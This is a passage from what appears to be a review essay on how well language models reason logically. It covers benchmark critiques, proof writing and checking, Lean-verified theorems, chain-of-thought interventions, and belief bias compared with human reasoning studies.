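| Model | Ordinary | Options shuffled | Hard, ordinary | Hard, compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 82.0 | 81.3 | 69.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 57.5 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 56.8 | 26.7 |
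| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.0 | 80.1 | 59.5 | 23.3 |
| o3 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 62.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 78.5 | 76.8 | 51.7 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 72.7 | 16.7 |

Shuffling the options changed every model's score by less than two points. Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" also made little difference. With compound options, the paper reports drops of 31% to 56%, but its table shows drops of 25.8 points (GPT-5.4) to 56.1 points (DeepSeek V3.2).

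#### Were the two sets comparable?

The "ordinary" and "compound" columns for hard questions cover different questions. Liu and colleagues took the 2,000 hardest questions, as judged from another model's reasoning, converted 539 to compound form and left the other 1,461 as they were. A program then chose each model's next question based on its earlier answers, up to 60 of each kind, so the models also answered different questions from one another. Some of the drop could come from the choice of questions. Giving each model the same questions in both forms would have avoided this.

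A further test on MMLU has a similar weakness. The paper describes a set of 128 questions, on which accuracy supposedly fell from 89.84% to 42.86%. The first figure is 115 correct answers out of 128, but no whole number out of 128 gives 42.86%, so the second must come from a different number of questions.

The 30 human volunteers answered the same 30 questions in both forms, scoring 84.0% on the original form and 79.5% on the form with compound options. The small drop suggests that people can understand the compound options, though anyone who had solved a question in one form would have found the other easier.

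#### How much does the scoring contribute?

With six options and any number of correct ones, there are 63 possible selections, so a random guess is right less than 2% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary question with four options. An answer with one option too many or too few counts as wrong.

Small errors can therefore cause a large drop. Suppose GPT-5.4 solved the underlying questions as often as the ordinary ones (57.5%), and then judged each of six options correctly 90% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get about 31% of the questions completely right, almost exactly its actual score.

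Across the models, accuracy was 31.2% when one option was correct and 12.4% when several were. Liu and colleagues examined 408 failures and found errors in combining the statements or choosing the options in 367, but errors in understanding the statements in only 86. In 58.3% of all responses to compound questions, the model stopped after finding one or two correct options, although its reasoning had identified others. So the models have trouble giving complete answers, but this doesn't mean that they can't follow the logic of the original questions.

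#### Is the answer key right?

The conversion assumes that one original option is true and the other three are false. But many exam questions ask for the best option, and a second-best option may still be partly right.

In one example, a scholar notes that ethnic groups who neither smoke nor drink live five to ten years less than groups who do, and infers that smoking and drinking may not affect lifespan. Statement II, that the abstaining groups have a very unhealthy diet, strongly challenges this inference. Statement III, that smoking and drinking are major causes of two deadly cancers, also challenges it. The answer key nevertheless counts "not III and not IV" as correct. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected that option because III challenges the argument. The paper's commentary also says that III challenges the argument, but still treats Claude's rejection of the option as a mistake.

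In another example, the answer key accepts "not II", but neither statement II nor its opposite follows from the premises. The key is therefore right only if "not II" means that II is unproved, rather than false. Liu and colleagues say that their method guarantees valid questions, but this is true only if every rejected option in the original exam is false and not just unproved. Their examples don't show how often this condition is not met.

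### Being right every time

People who rely on a model for a routine task need it to be right every time, however they word the request. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this with 544 elementary text and image prompts. In one, the model must say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, with variants that change the wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

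The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across a whole family of prompts, they averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%.

Rewording explains only part of this gap, because the test also repeats each prompt. We can infer the repetition from the scores. If a model got at most 4% of single tries wrong and answered each of a family's four variants once, it would fail at most 16% of families. The lowest-scoring of the five models failed 19.5%, so the family score must require more than four correct answers.

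If success on a family requires four correct answers on each of its four variants, a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would succeed on only about 61% of families. The actual average is 85.8%, which suggests that the errors cluster in a few families where these models are persistently unreliable.

We can also learn little about logic from the results, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five recent models failed it at least once in four tries, so models would presumably score higher on simple tasks in general.

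### Why some changes matter more than others

The effects differ so much partly because some models had more room to reason and some rewordings added more work. Nonsense words in LogicSkills and shuffled options in the exam questions added almost no work, and scores barely moved. Pashby's invented kinship terms gave the models definitions to keep track of, but this mattered much less when they had room to reason. Compound options required the models to get several judgements right at once, and scores fell sharply even for reasoning models.

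The rewritten rules about Aurora fit this pattern less well. o3 could reason before answering, and undoing a double negation takes only a step or two. o3 also judged validity almost perfectly in LogicSkills, so a large effect on it would be surprising if the rewritten sentences were clear.

Researchers could check this fairly easily, because every problem in the study already has a version in formulas. They could give o3 the original and rewritten formulas without the English, and run each version several times. If its answers agreed, the English sentences would be the likely cause of the changes. If they still differed by more than the run-to-run baseline, o3 would have trouble with equivalent forms.

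## Do right answers rest on valid steps?

Most of the scores so far count right answers, and a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. On true-or-false questions, a model that reasons correctly on 60% of the items and guesses on the rest will score about 80%. Longer answers are harder to guess, but a large share of the right ones can still rest on bad reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite a 2025 study in which Mahdavi and colleagues read models' full solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Among solutions with a right final answer, only 12.5% of o1's were right throughout, and none of DeepSeek R1's were. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best models of 2026 write far better proofs.

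### A correct conclusion with an invalid proof

One ProofGrid problem has premises about A, B and C. Suppose these letters mean "Ann comes", "Ben comes" and "Cal comes". Without the parts that the proof doesn't need, the premises are:

1. If Ben and Cal both come or both stay away, Cal comes.
2. If Ben comes, Ann comes.
3. If Ann comes, Ben and Cal both come.
4. Cal stays away or Ann comes.

GPT-5 had to prove that Ann and Cal both come. This conclusion does follow from the premises, but GPT-5's proof left one step unjustified. To show that Ann comes, it took the two halves of premise 4 in turn. In the first case Ann comes, so there is nothing left to prove. In the second case Cal stays away, and GPT-5 asserted that Ann comes without showing why. A test that graded only a yes-or-no answer on whether the conclusion follows would have accepted a "yes" based on this reasoning.

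A valid proof starts by supposing that Ann stays away:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (B ↔ C) → C | Premise |
| 2 | B → A | Premise |
| 3 | A → (B ∧ C) | Premise |
| 4 | ¬C ∨ A | Premise |
| 5 | ¬A | Temporary assumption |
| 6 | ¬B | Lines 2 and 5: if Ben came, Ann would too |
| 7 | ¬C | Lines 4 and 5: only one alternative is left |
| 8 | B ↔ C | Lines 6 and 7: both stay away |
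| 9 | C | Lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | Contradiction | Lines 7 and 9 |
| 11 | A | The assumption in line 5 led to a contradiction |
| 12 | B ∧ C | Lines 3 and 11 |
| 13 | C | Second half of line 12 |
| 14 | A ∧ C | Lines 11 and 13 |

Logicians call this style of proof natural deduction. Each line is a premise, a temporary assumption, or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. Lines 6 to 10 depend on the assumption that Ann stays away, so the proof can't use them after line 11 drops that assumption.

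A program can check such a proof without knowing what the letters mean. At GPT-5's faulty step, the program looks for A among the premises, the current assumptions and the lines already proved. It doesn't find A there, so it rejects the proof. A program that works correctly will reject any proof with an invalid step.

### How well do models write and check proofs?

Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models, released from late 2024 onwards, on ProofGrid's 15 tasks. Their checker tolerates small slips and finds the first real error. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a sound plan but split "P and Q and R" into "P and Q" and "R", although the prompt's instructions were to split off P first. A strict checker would reject the proof because of this step, even though the step is logically valid.

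The table gives the percentage of correct proofs on two of the writing tasks. The first has 400 short problems, most with no more than three letters. In the second, the premises are that each part of a circuit behaves in a certain way when it works and that the output is wrong. The model must prove that at least one part is faulty. The models' proofs were about ten times as long on this task as on the first.

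| Model | Short, strict | Short, slips ignored | Circuits, strict | Circuits, slips ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 35 | 0 | 1 |
| o3 | 53 | 80 | 6 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 94 | 3 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 12 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 10 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 | 44 | 94 |

The more lenient scores are the better guide to whether a model's reasoning is valid, because the strict ones also measure how exactly it follows an unfamiliar notation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that even a brilliant logician would make some mistakes in a new notation, but that this one is very simple and the prompt included examples.

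The best models almost always write a valid proof for the short problems. If errors were independent and equally likely on every line, a model that scored 99% on short proofs would score about 90% on proofs ten times as long. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% on the circuit problems, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14%, so length alone can't explain Claude's failures.

On a harder proof-writing task, whose problems include colouring graphs, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. Yet o4-mini had reportedly scored 99.5% on AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers. A score on final answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a model writes proofs. The gap doesn't show that o4-mini reached its AIME answers by bad reasoning, because the two tests differ in much more than how they are marked.

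One of the checking tasks measures the gap between right answers and right reasons more directly. Models read 300 proofs, half of them flawed, and had to judge whether each was correct and identify the first error in each flawed one. GPT-4o scored 51% when only its verdict counted and 23% when it also had to find the error. For o3 the scores were 92% and 82%, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro 97% and 94%. Since only the flawed proofs have an error to find, GPT-4o's 28-point gap means that it recognized more than half of them as flawed but failed to identify the first error.

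### Steps that models reject when they see them alone

Models often reject a faulty step from their own proofs when asked about it separately. For example, a model might write "Cal stays away, so Ann comes" in a proof, but answer "no" when asked separately whether "Ann comes" follows from "Cal stays away".

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's Epistemic Stability Index measures how well a model's outputs on related tasks agree, for example whether the steps in its proofs match its separate judgements of what follows logically. They report that even top models are highly unstable, sometimes on tasks where the models score well.

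Like other measures of consistency, the index needs to be read alongside accuracy, and ordinary mistakes will produce some disagreement.

When a model writes a faulty step in a proof but rejects the same step shown alone, the error looks more like a slip than a missing concept, because the model can identify the mistake even if it doesn't reliably do so while writing a proof. Arkoudas took a different view of GPT-4's errors in 2023, arguing that they revealed missing concepts and were not mere slips.

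Arkoudas judges newer models much more favourably, by the same standard he used in 2023. He and Batzoglou write that these models have "largely sound 'mental models' of logical reasoning" but are much worse at turning a plan into a formal proof.

ProofGrid tested 24 models but not GPT-4, so it can't show whether he was right about that model. But GPT-4o, released in 2024, wrote about 60 of the 400 short proofs correctly. It could hardly have guessed them line by line, so calling it "utterly incapable of reasoning" would be too harsh.

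### Proofs of new theorems

Mathematicians also use formal languages, and the most popular is Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean has a library of nearly 300,000 proved theorems that new proofs can use.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It says, roughly, that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, 2026), the models produced the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version passed the check the next day. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

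This is stronger evidence of deductive ability than any ProofGrid score. The models can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, and a long proof can't pass a mechanical check by luck, so they must have found a valid argument that experts had missed for 35 years. This is not an isolated success. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

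Models have also become much better at translating proofs into formal language, which earlier systems did poorly. People needed about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. Hales reports that Anthropic's AI formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and produced 13 million lines.

#### What does a Lean check cover?

When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids, Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That is fair for the theorem as written in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem.

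Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. If the Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this statement as well-formed but reject any attempted proof. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove than the intended one are more dangerous.

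A paper's Lean code may also cover only part of its argument. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the Lean code for a paper that proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem.

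Even when the statements match, a Lean proof doesn't show that every sentence of the original prose proof was valid, because the person or model translating it may have filled gaps or corrected mistakes.

#### Why a proof says little about everyday reliability

A checked proof shows what a model can do at its best, but doesn't show how often it succeeds. If a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, and a checker rejects every invalid proof, the model has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 100 attempts. Someone who asks the same model an ordinary question usually gets a single, unchecked answer.

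Errors are harder to catch without a formal check. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a formal proof in Lean. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), about attempts at ten research-level problems, reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

*Where Deduction Breaks Down* tested five frontier models on research-level mathematics, running each problem 100 times. The best success rate was 24% for a single attempt and 39% for at least one success in three attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, a 24% success rate would have risen to 56% over three. The successes were therefore concentrated in certain problems, and retrying helped less with the others.

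The models behind the autumn proofs might well score higher, but some of the tested models cited theorems that don't exist, with made-up authors and theorem numbers, and reasoned correctly from them. Such an argument can be valid and still prove nothing, because its premises are false. In Lean, a model would have to prove the invented theorem or openly add it as an assumption.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

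Even a valid chain of thought may not be what led to the answer. People sometimes decide by instinct and then write a good argument for their decision, and a model could do something similar. This matters to someone who reads a chain of thought to find out why a model gave its answer, though not to a mathematician who only needs a proof.

A model's written steps probably contribute to its answer, since they become part of the text it works from. More reasoning raised GPT-5's score on StepGame and almost closed the performance gap between ordinary and invented words in Pashby's kinship problems. These results show that writing steps helps, but not that the answer depends on the content of each step.

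#### Changing the steps

One way to test whether right answers rest on valid steps is to change a model's chain of thought partway through. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine fairly small reasoning models, using mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. They interrupted each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false fact or a Wikipedia paragraph, or rephrasing everything written so far. Each model then continued its own altered chain eight times.

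The models generally recovered, and in most cases at least five of the eight continuations almost always reached the right answer. Larger models did better. Early changes did more harm than late ones, perhaps because a chain that is 90% complete often already contains most of the solution.

Models may recover because they check what they have written, or because the answer never depended on the altered step. Their responses to disruptions suggest checking. They often wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", and irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the chain of reasoning more than three times as long. A model that ignored the change would probably not write so much more.

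But some of the inserted mistakes may have been easy to notice. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. (The original is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12.) The inserted false fact was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. This contradicts the problem, so a model could reject it by rereading the question.

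Rephrasing the chain lowered accuracy even though it was meant to preserve the content, so the answer depended on the chain's style as well as its logic. The researchers compared 100 rephrased chains with the originals and found that rephrasing removed expressions of doubt and led to shorter chains, so the models may have checked their work less. Rephrasing also changed all the earlier text, while the other changes each altered a single step.

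Reasoning models are also better at finding mistakes when asked to. In chains of thought about logical deduction, o3 located the first error, if there was one, 82.7% of the time, compared with 40.7% for GPT-4. In a closer comparison, between two versions of a Qwen model, the reasoning version scored 76.8% and the ordinary one 57.2%, though they were almost equal at finding errors in arithmetic.

#### Is the chain real reasoning?

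Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the scientific question "far from settled". It contrasts Apple's finding that accuracy collapsed on larger puzzles with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and an open problem that an OpenAI model solved in one attempt in May 2026.

None of this evidence directly shows whether a model's written steps cause its answer. A model that depends entirely on its chain of reasoning will still fail a long puzzle if it makes one mistake in the chain. The olympiad results show that models can write good proofs, but a model could in principle settle on an answer before writing a good proof.

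In a 2024 study cited by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, Nguyen and colleagues gave models questions that required combining several facts. The models' answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning, and the gap grew with model size. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that bigger models may be able to answer from stored knowledge without needing to reason. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found the opposite in ProofGrid, where the best models had the smallest gap between how often they judged a proof correctly and how often they identified its error.

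The two findings are compatible if the chain matters more for some questions than for others. A large model may have learned the facts in a question about people or places during training, so it can answer correctly despite a bad chain. It can't retrieve the answer to a newly generated logic problem this way. If it also can't solve the problem without writing out steps, a correct answer probably depends largely on those steps.

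## Do models make the same errors as people?

Facts that a model learned in training can mislead it in a logic problem, where only the premises count. People similarly tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion. Models released up to 2024 did this too and shared several other human errors, but they also made mistakes that people make much less often. By 2025 the best reasoning models had almost stopped judging simple arguments by whether the conclusion was believable.

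### How people go wrong

Psychologists separate logic from belief by varying both. Here is one argument in four versions:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All mammals breathe air. Whales are mammals. So whales breathe air. | All mammals lay eggs. Whales are mammals. So whales lay eggs. |
| Invalid | All mammals breathe air. Whales breathe air. So whales are mammals. | All mammals breathe air. Lizards breathe air. So lizards are mammals. |

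The two valid versions have the same form, and the false premise about eggs doesn't change that. The invalid versions have the same form as the faulty argument about Zindle. The lizard version shows that this form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so the whale version beside it is invalid too, even though whales are mammals.

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) summarises the classic experiments on belief bias, a content effect in which people judge an argument's validity partly by whether its conclusion is believable. In 1983 Evans, Barston and Pollard found that people judged invalid arguments with believable conclusions to be valid about 90% of the time. People also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this tendency was weaker.

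Another content effect appears in a card puzzle that Wason published in 1968. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check it, you need to turn over D and 7, because only a D without a 3 can break the rule. Most people choose D, but they choose 3 far more often than 7.

People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Many then correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Some familiar rules help less. In one study, even academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time.

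Psychologists also study illusory inferences, which seem obviously right to almost everybody but are invalid. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) describes similar fallacies in syllogisms. Told that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists, but an artist who doesn't bake could still be a chemist. The valid conclusion, if there are any bakers, is that some chemists are not artists. Only 3% of people's answers gave that conclusion.

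### Content effects in three tasks

Lampinen's team gave the same newly written problems to people and to five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. An early version of the study, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, came out in 2022, before ChatGPT. For the 2024 version, 625 people each answered one question from each of three tasks, and another 360 later did a repeat of the hardest task. In the main tests of the models, the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the permitted answers, without having it write out its reasoning.

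The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". The correct ending, "seas are smaller than puddles", is false in the real world. People and models both did well, and the researchers found no clear effect of content on accuracy.

On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when belief supported the correct answer. They mostly erred by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The answers from Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 depended more on an argument's content than on its logic.

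The third task was Wason's puzzle, with 72 realistic rules and 72 arbitrary ones. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. People did no better than that overall, even when the researchers offered a bonus. The slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The five models generally did better than people. They also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, although the evidence for this difference was marginal for two of them.

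People and models also chose different wrong cards. People often picked the two cards that the rule mentions, such as D and 3, or picked both letters or both numbers. The models made fewer of these mistakes and more often picked a card the rule doesn't apply to, such as F. This finding is tentative, because the models' errors looked more like people's under another scoring method. People could also click on one card at a time and reconsider, whereas a model had to give both cards at once.

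### Errors that have nothing to do with belief

Eisape and colleagues used unrelated terms, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that prior beliefs would not affect the answers. They tested four sizes of PaLM 2 on 1,920 problems covering all 64 ways of pairing two premises, and compared the results with those of 139 people. The answer choices for each problem were eight conclusions and "nothing follows". At least one conclusion follows from 27 of the pairs, and "nothing follows" is the correct answer for the other 37.

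On the 27 pairs of premises, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. The pairs that were hard for the models were also hard for people, but the larger models solved some that most people got wrong. One example is "some bakers are artists" and "no bakers are chemists", which together imply that some artists are not chemists.

The models shared two human habits. People prefer to keep terms in the order they met them. Given "some artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", they tend to conclude that some artists are chemists, although "some chemists are artists" follows just as well. All four models had this preference, somewhat more strongly than people. The three fallacies that people commit most confidently, relative to how often they are right, also stood out in the models' answers. Across all 27 pairs of premises, the larger models were more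 like people in how their confidence compared with their accuracy.

But the models almost never answered "nothing follows", even when it was correct. People are reluctant to give this answer too, though much less so. The prompt was partly responsible, because the models did give the answer when the question was worded differently.

Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, found the same reluctance in Meta's LLaMA models and tried to correct it. In six earlier studies, people got about 45% of the valid problems right and 41% of the problems where no conclusion follows. The table gives the models' percentages.

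| Model | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Nothing follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, step-by-step prompt | 70.7 | 52.6 | 0.8 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, five solved examples of the same form | 77.2 | 73.1 | 1.4 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, trained on nonsense words | 94.9 | 99.4 | 97.1 |
| LLaMA-3 70B, trained to follow instructions | 54.4 | 57.4 | 32.5 |

The second row shows that when no conclusion followed from the premises, the model failed to answer "nothing follows", even though all five examples in the prompt had that answer.

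Instead, the smaller model seems to have matched its conclusions to the words "all", "some" and "no" in the premises. A reasoner who does this will conclude that some artists are chemists when told that some artists are bakers and some bakers are chemists. Psychologists proposed this "atmosphere" theory to explain human errors. It predicted 83% of the model's mistakes on problems where nothing follows and 63% on problems with a valid conclusion.

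Training on nonsense words removed both the reluctance and the belief bias. But the training covered all 64 pairs, so the model may have learned the answer to each one instead of the underlying rules. With nonsense words, its accuracy fell from 99% with two premises to 85% with four, which Bertolazzi and colleagues take as a possible sign of pattern matching.

### Does written reasoning remove the effect?

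LLaMA-3 8B showed belief bias even with a step-by-step prompt, but newer models benefit much more from writing out their steps. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models on 1,280 syllogisms in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. The table gives percentages of correct judgements for two of them. Qwen3-14B is a reasoning model.

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, no steps | Qwen2.5-32B, with steps | Qwen3-14B, no steps | Qwen3-14B, with steps |
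|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

The researchers measured the content effect as how much better a model did, on average, when belief and logic favored the same answer than when they conflicted. When Qwen2.5 answered without writing out steps, the difference was 39 points on valid arguments and 31 on invalid ones, an average of 35. Writing out steps cut the average to about 9 points for Qwen2.5, and from 21 to under 2 for Qwen3.

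They then looked for the source of the effect inside the models. They averaged a model's internal states just before it answered "valid" and subtracted the average for "invalid". This gave a direction they could add to the model's state to push it towards answering "valid". They found a second direction in the same way, from the model's judgements of whether single statements were true.

The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For two control concepts, the similarity stayed close to zero. Pushing a model along the "true" direction could also make it call an invalid argument valid. Another adjustment, designed to separate truth from validity, cut Qwen2.5's content effect from 35 points to 7 without lowering its accuracy.

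This is good evidence that these models partly confuse validity with truth. It doesn't explain why writing out steps helps, because the two directions remained about as similar when the models did so. Perhaps the steps usually determine the answer before this confusion can affect it.

### Bias, or a habit of saying "invalid"?

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared their accuracy when logic and belief agree with their accuracy when the two conflict. The gap was under two points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B, but 28 points for Qwen3-Next Thinking, another reasoning model.

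Those 28 points probably don't show severe belief bias. Half of the problems used nonsense words, and the researchers grouped the conclusions of these problems with the unbelievable ones. The paper's totals imply that logic and belief "agree" in 64 invalid arguments and only 18 valid ones, while the rest of the problems include 20 invalid arguments and 58 valid ones. A model that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points.

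Qwen3-Next Thinking correctly classified almost every invalid argument but only 43% of the valid ones. A model with those two accuracy rates and no belief bias would have a gap of about 30 points, so its tendency to answer "invalid" accounts for the whole result.

Poddar and colleagues also checked how often the models' answers matched the believability of the conclusion. The best models matched it about 52% of the time. The prompt asked only about validity, and perfect judgements of validity would match believability on 82 of the 160 problems, or 51%, so the result shows that the best models did as instructed. The researchers instead inferred that these models struggle to judge plausibility.

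### SemEval-2026 Task 11

In 2026, SemEval, a series of competitions in language technology, included a task that scored systems on accuracy and content effect together. The systems had to judge syllogisms in English and, in two of the four subtasks, in 11 other languages. In one example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them.

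Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, give the final formula, with accuracy and content effect in percentage points:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The English test had 191 problems, about 48 for each combination of validity and plausibility. A system that got them all right would score 100, but a single mistake would produce a content effect of about 1, and the penalty for that would lower the score to 58.

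Kartáč and colleagues simulated systems that were equally accurate on all four kinds of problem and so had no bias. Chance alone gave most of them a content effect above zero. They calculated that an unbiased system with 98% accuracy has an expected content effect of about 2.3, which lowers its score to about 45. Only four entries in the English subtask had a content effect that differed significantly from those of the simulated systems, so the ranking depended heavily on luck.

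The measure also mixes belief bias with a preference for one answer. It averages the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the gap between valid and invalid ones. A system that always answered "invalid" would have a content effect of 50, even though its answers did not depend on content.

Several teams tried to remove the content from the problem. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that reduces each syllogism to its structure. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes one where several models vote and the solver Z3 decides close cases. Kartáč's team had a small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B Thinking, translate each sentence separately for a theorem prover. On the team's own validation problems, this system scored 95.8% with a content effect of 2.3, while the same model judging the arguments directly scored 84.2% with a content effect of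 14.7.

Small reasoning models may still be biased, though some of those 14.7 points could come from favouring one answer. Four stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed almost no bias on short syllogisms, but they also made almost no mistakes, which left little room for any to appear. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and testing those would require longer arguments with tempting false conclusions.

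### Why would models and people make similar errors?

Models may copy human errors from their training text, which contains bad arguments as well as good ones. A model that predicts such text well will sometimes continue an argument with the mistake a person would make. If so, models should reproduce particular human errors, even those that serve no purpose, and removing faulty arguments from the training text should reduce these errors. The preference for keeping terms in order and the shared fallacies both fit this explanation, because they appeared in problems where belief couldn't affect the answer. Copying could also explain why models avoid "nothing follows", since people probably seldom write that. It doesn't by itself explain why larger PaLM 2 models solved syllogisms that most people get wrong.

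Another possibility is that people and models have adapted separately to the same world. Believable conclusions are usually true, so relying on belief saves people effort and helps a model predict text, most of which describes familiar things. If so, the content effect should appear even in a model never trained on a bad argument. It should disappear if training makes content useless as a guide, as happened when LLaMA-3 8B was trained on nonsense words, though that result is also consistent with the copying explanation.

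Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest something similar in their 2025 paper. Most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. A model rarely sees a valid argument for something absurd, so it may learn to treat validity and truth as nearly the same thing. This is still a conjecture, and it would explain only the content effect, not why models prefer conclusions in a particular order.

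The resemblance may also be partly superficial, with different processes producing similar scores. That would explain why people and models differ in the details. The models chose different wrong cards from people in Wason's puzzle and answered "nothing follows" far less often. Eisape's team also found that Meta's Llama 2 models struggled with some syllogisms that people find easy, such as "some artists are bakers, all bakers are chemists".

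*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) found that models often treat two related inferences about obligation inconsistently: if answering a question is obligatory, it is permitted, and so if it is not permitted, it is not obligatory. Psychologists commonly assume that people reason better about what someone must do than about what someone knows. The models did not consistently show this advantage, although they showed content effects in both areas.

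Some evidence points to a closer resemblance. Lampinen's team found that people and models tended to miss the same individual problems, even among problems with the same type of content. The models were also less confident on the sentence completions and syllogisms that took people longer. But these correlations don't show that people and models reason the same way, since some problems may be harder for any reasoner. There is at best a loose parallel in Wason's task, where extra time helped people with realistic rules and writing out steps helped strong models with arbitrary ones.

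These explanations can all be partly right. The differences in detail are hard to explain if models reason just as people do, but they don't rule out copying or adaptation as the source of the shared errors. Lampinen and colleagues propose testing the explanations by changing the training data. For example, researchers could train one model on text without invalid arguments and another on text in which valid arguments are as likely to have false conclusions as true ones. The content effect should shrink in the first model if it comes from copying bad arguments, and in the second if it comes from the usual link between validity and truth.

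## When is a comparison of model and human scores fair?

A comparison is fair only if people and models answer the same questions under similar conditions. The conditions differed in the card-puzzle experiments, where only people could reconsider after choosing a card. A fair comparison also needs a clearly described group of people, enough questions and a reliable answer key. Many of the human scores in research on logical reasoning fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

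### Competence and performance

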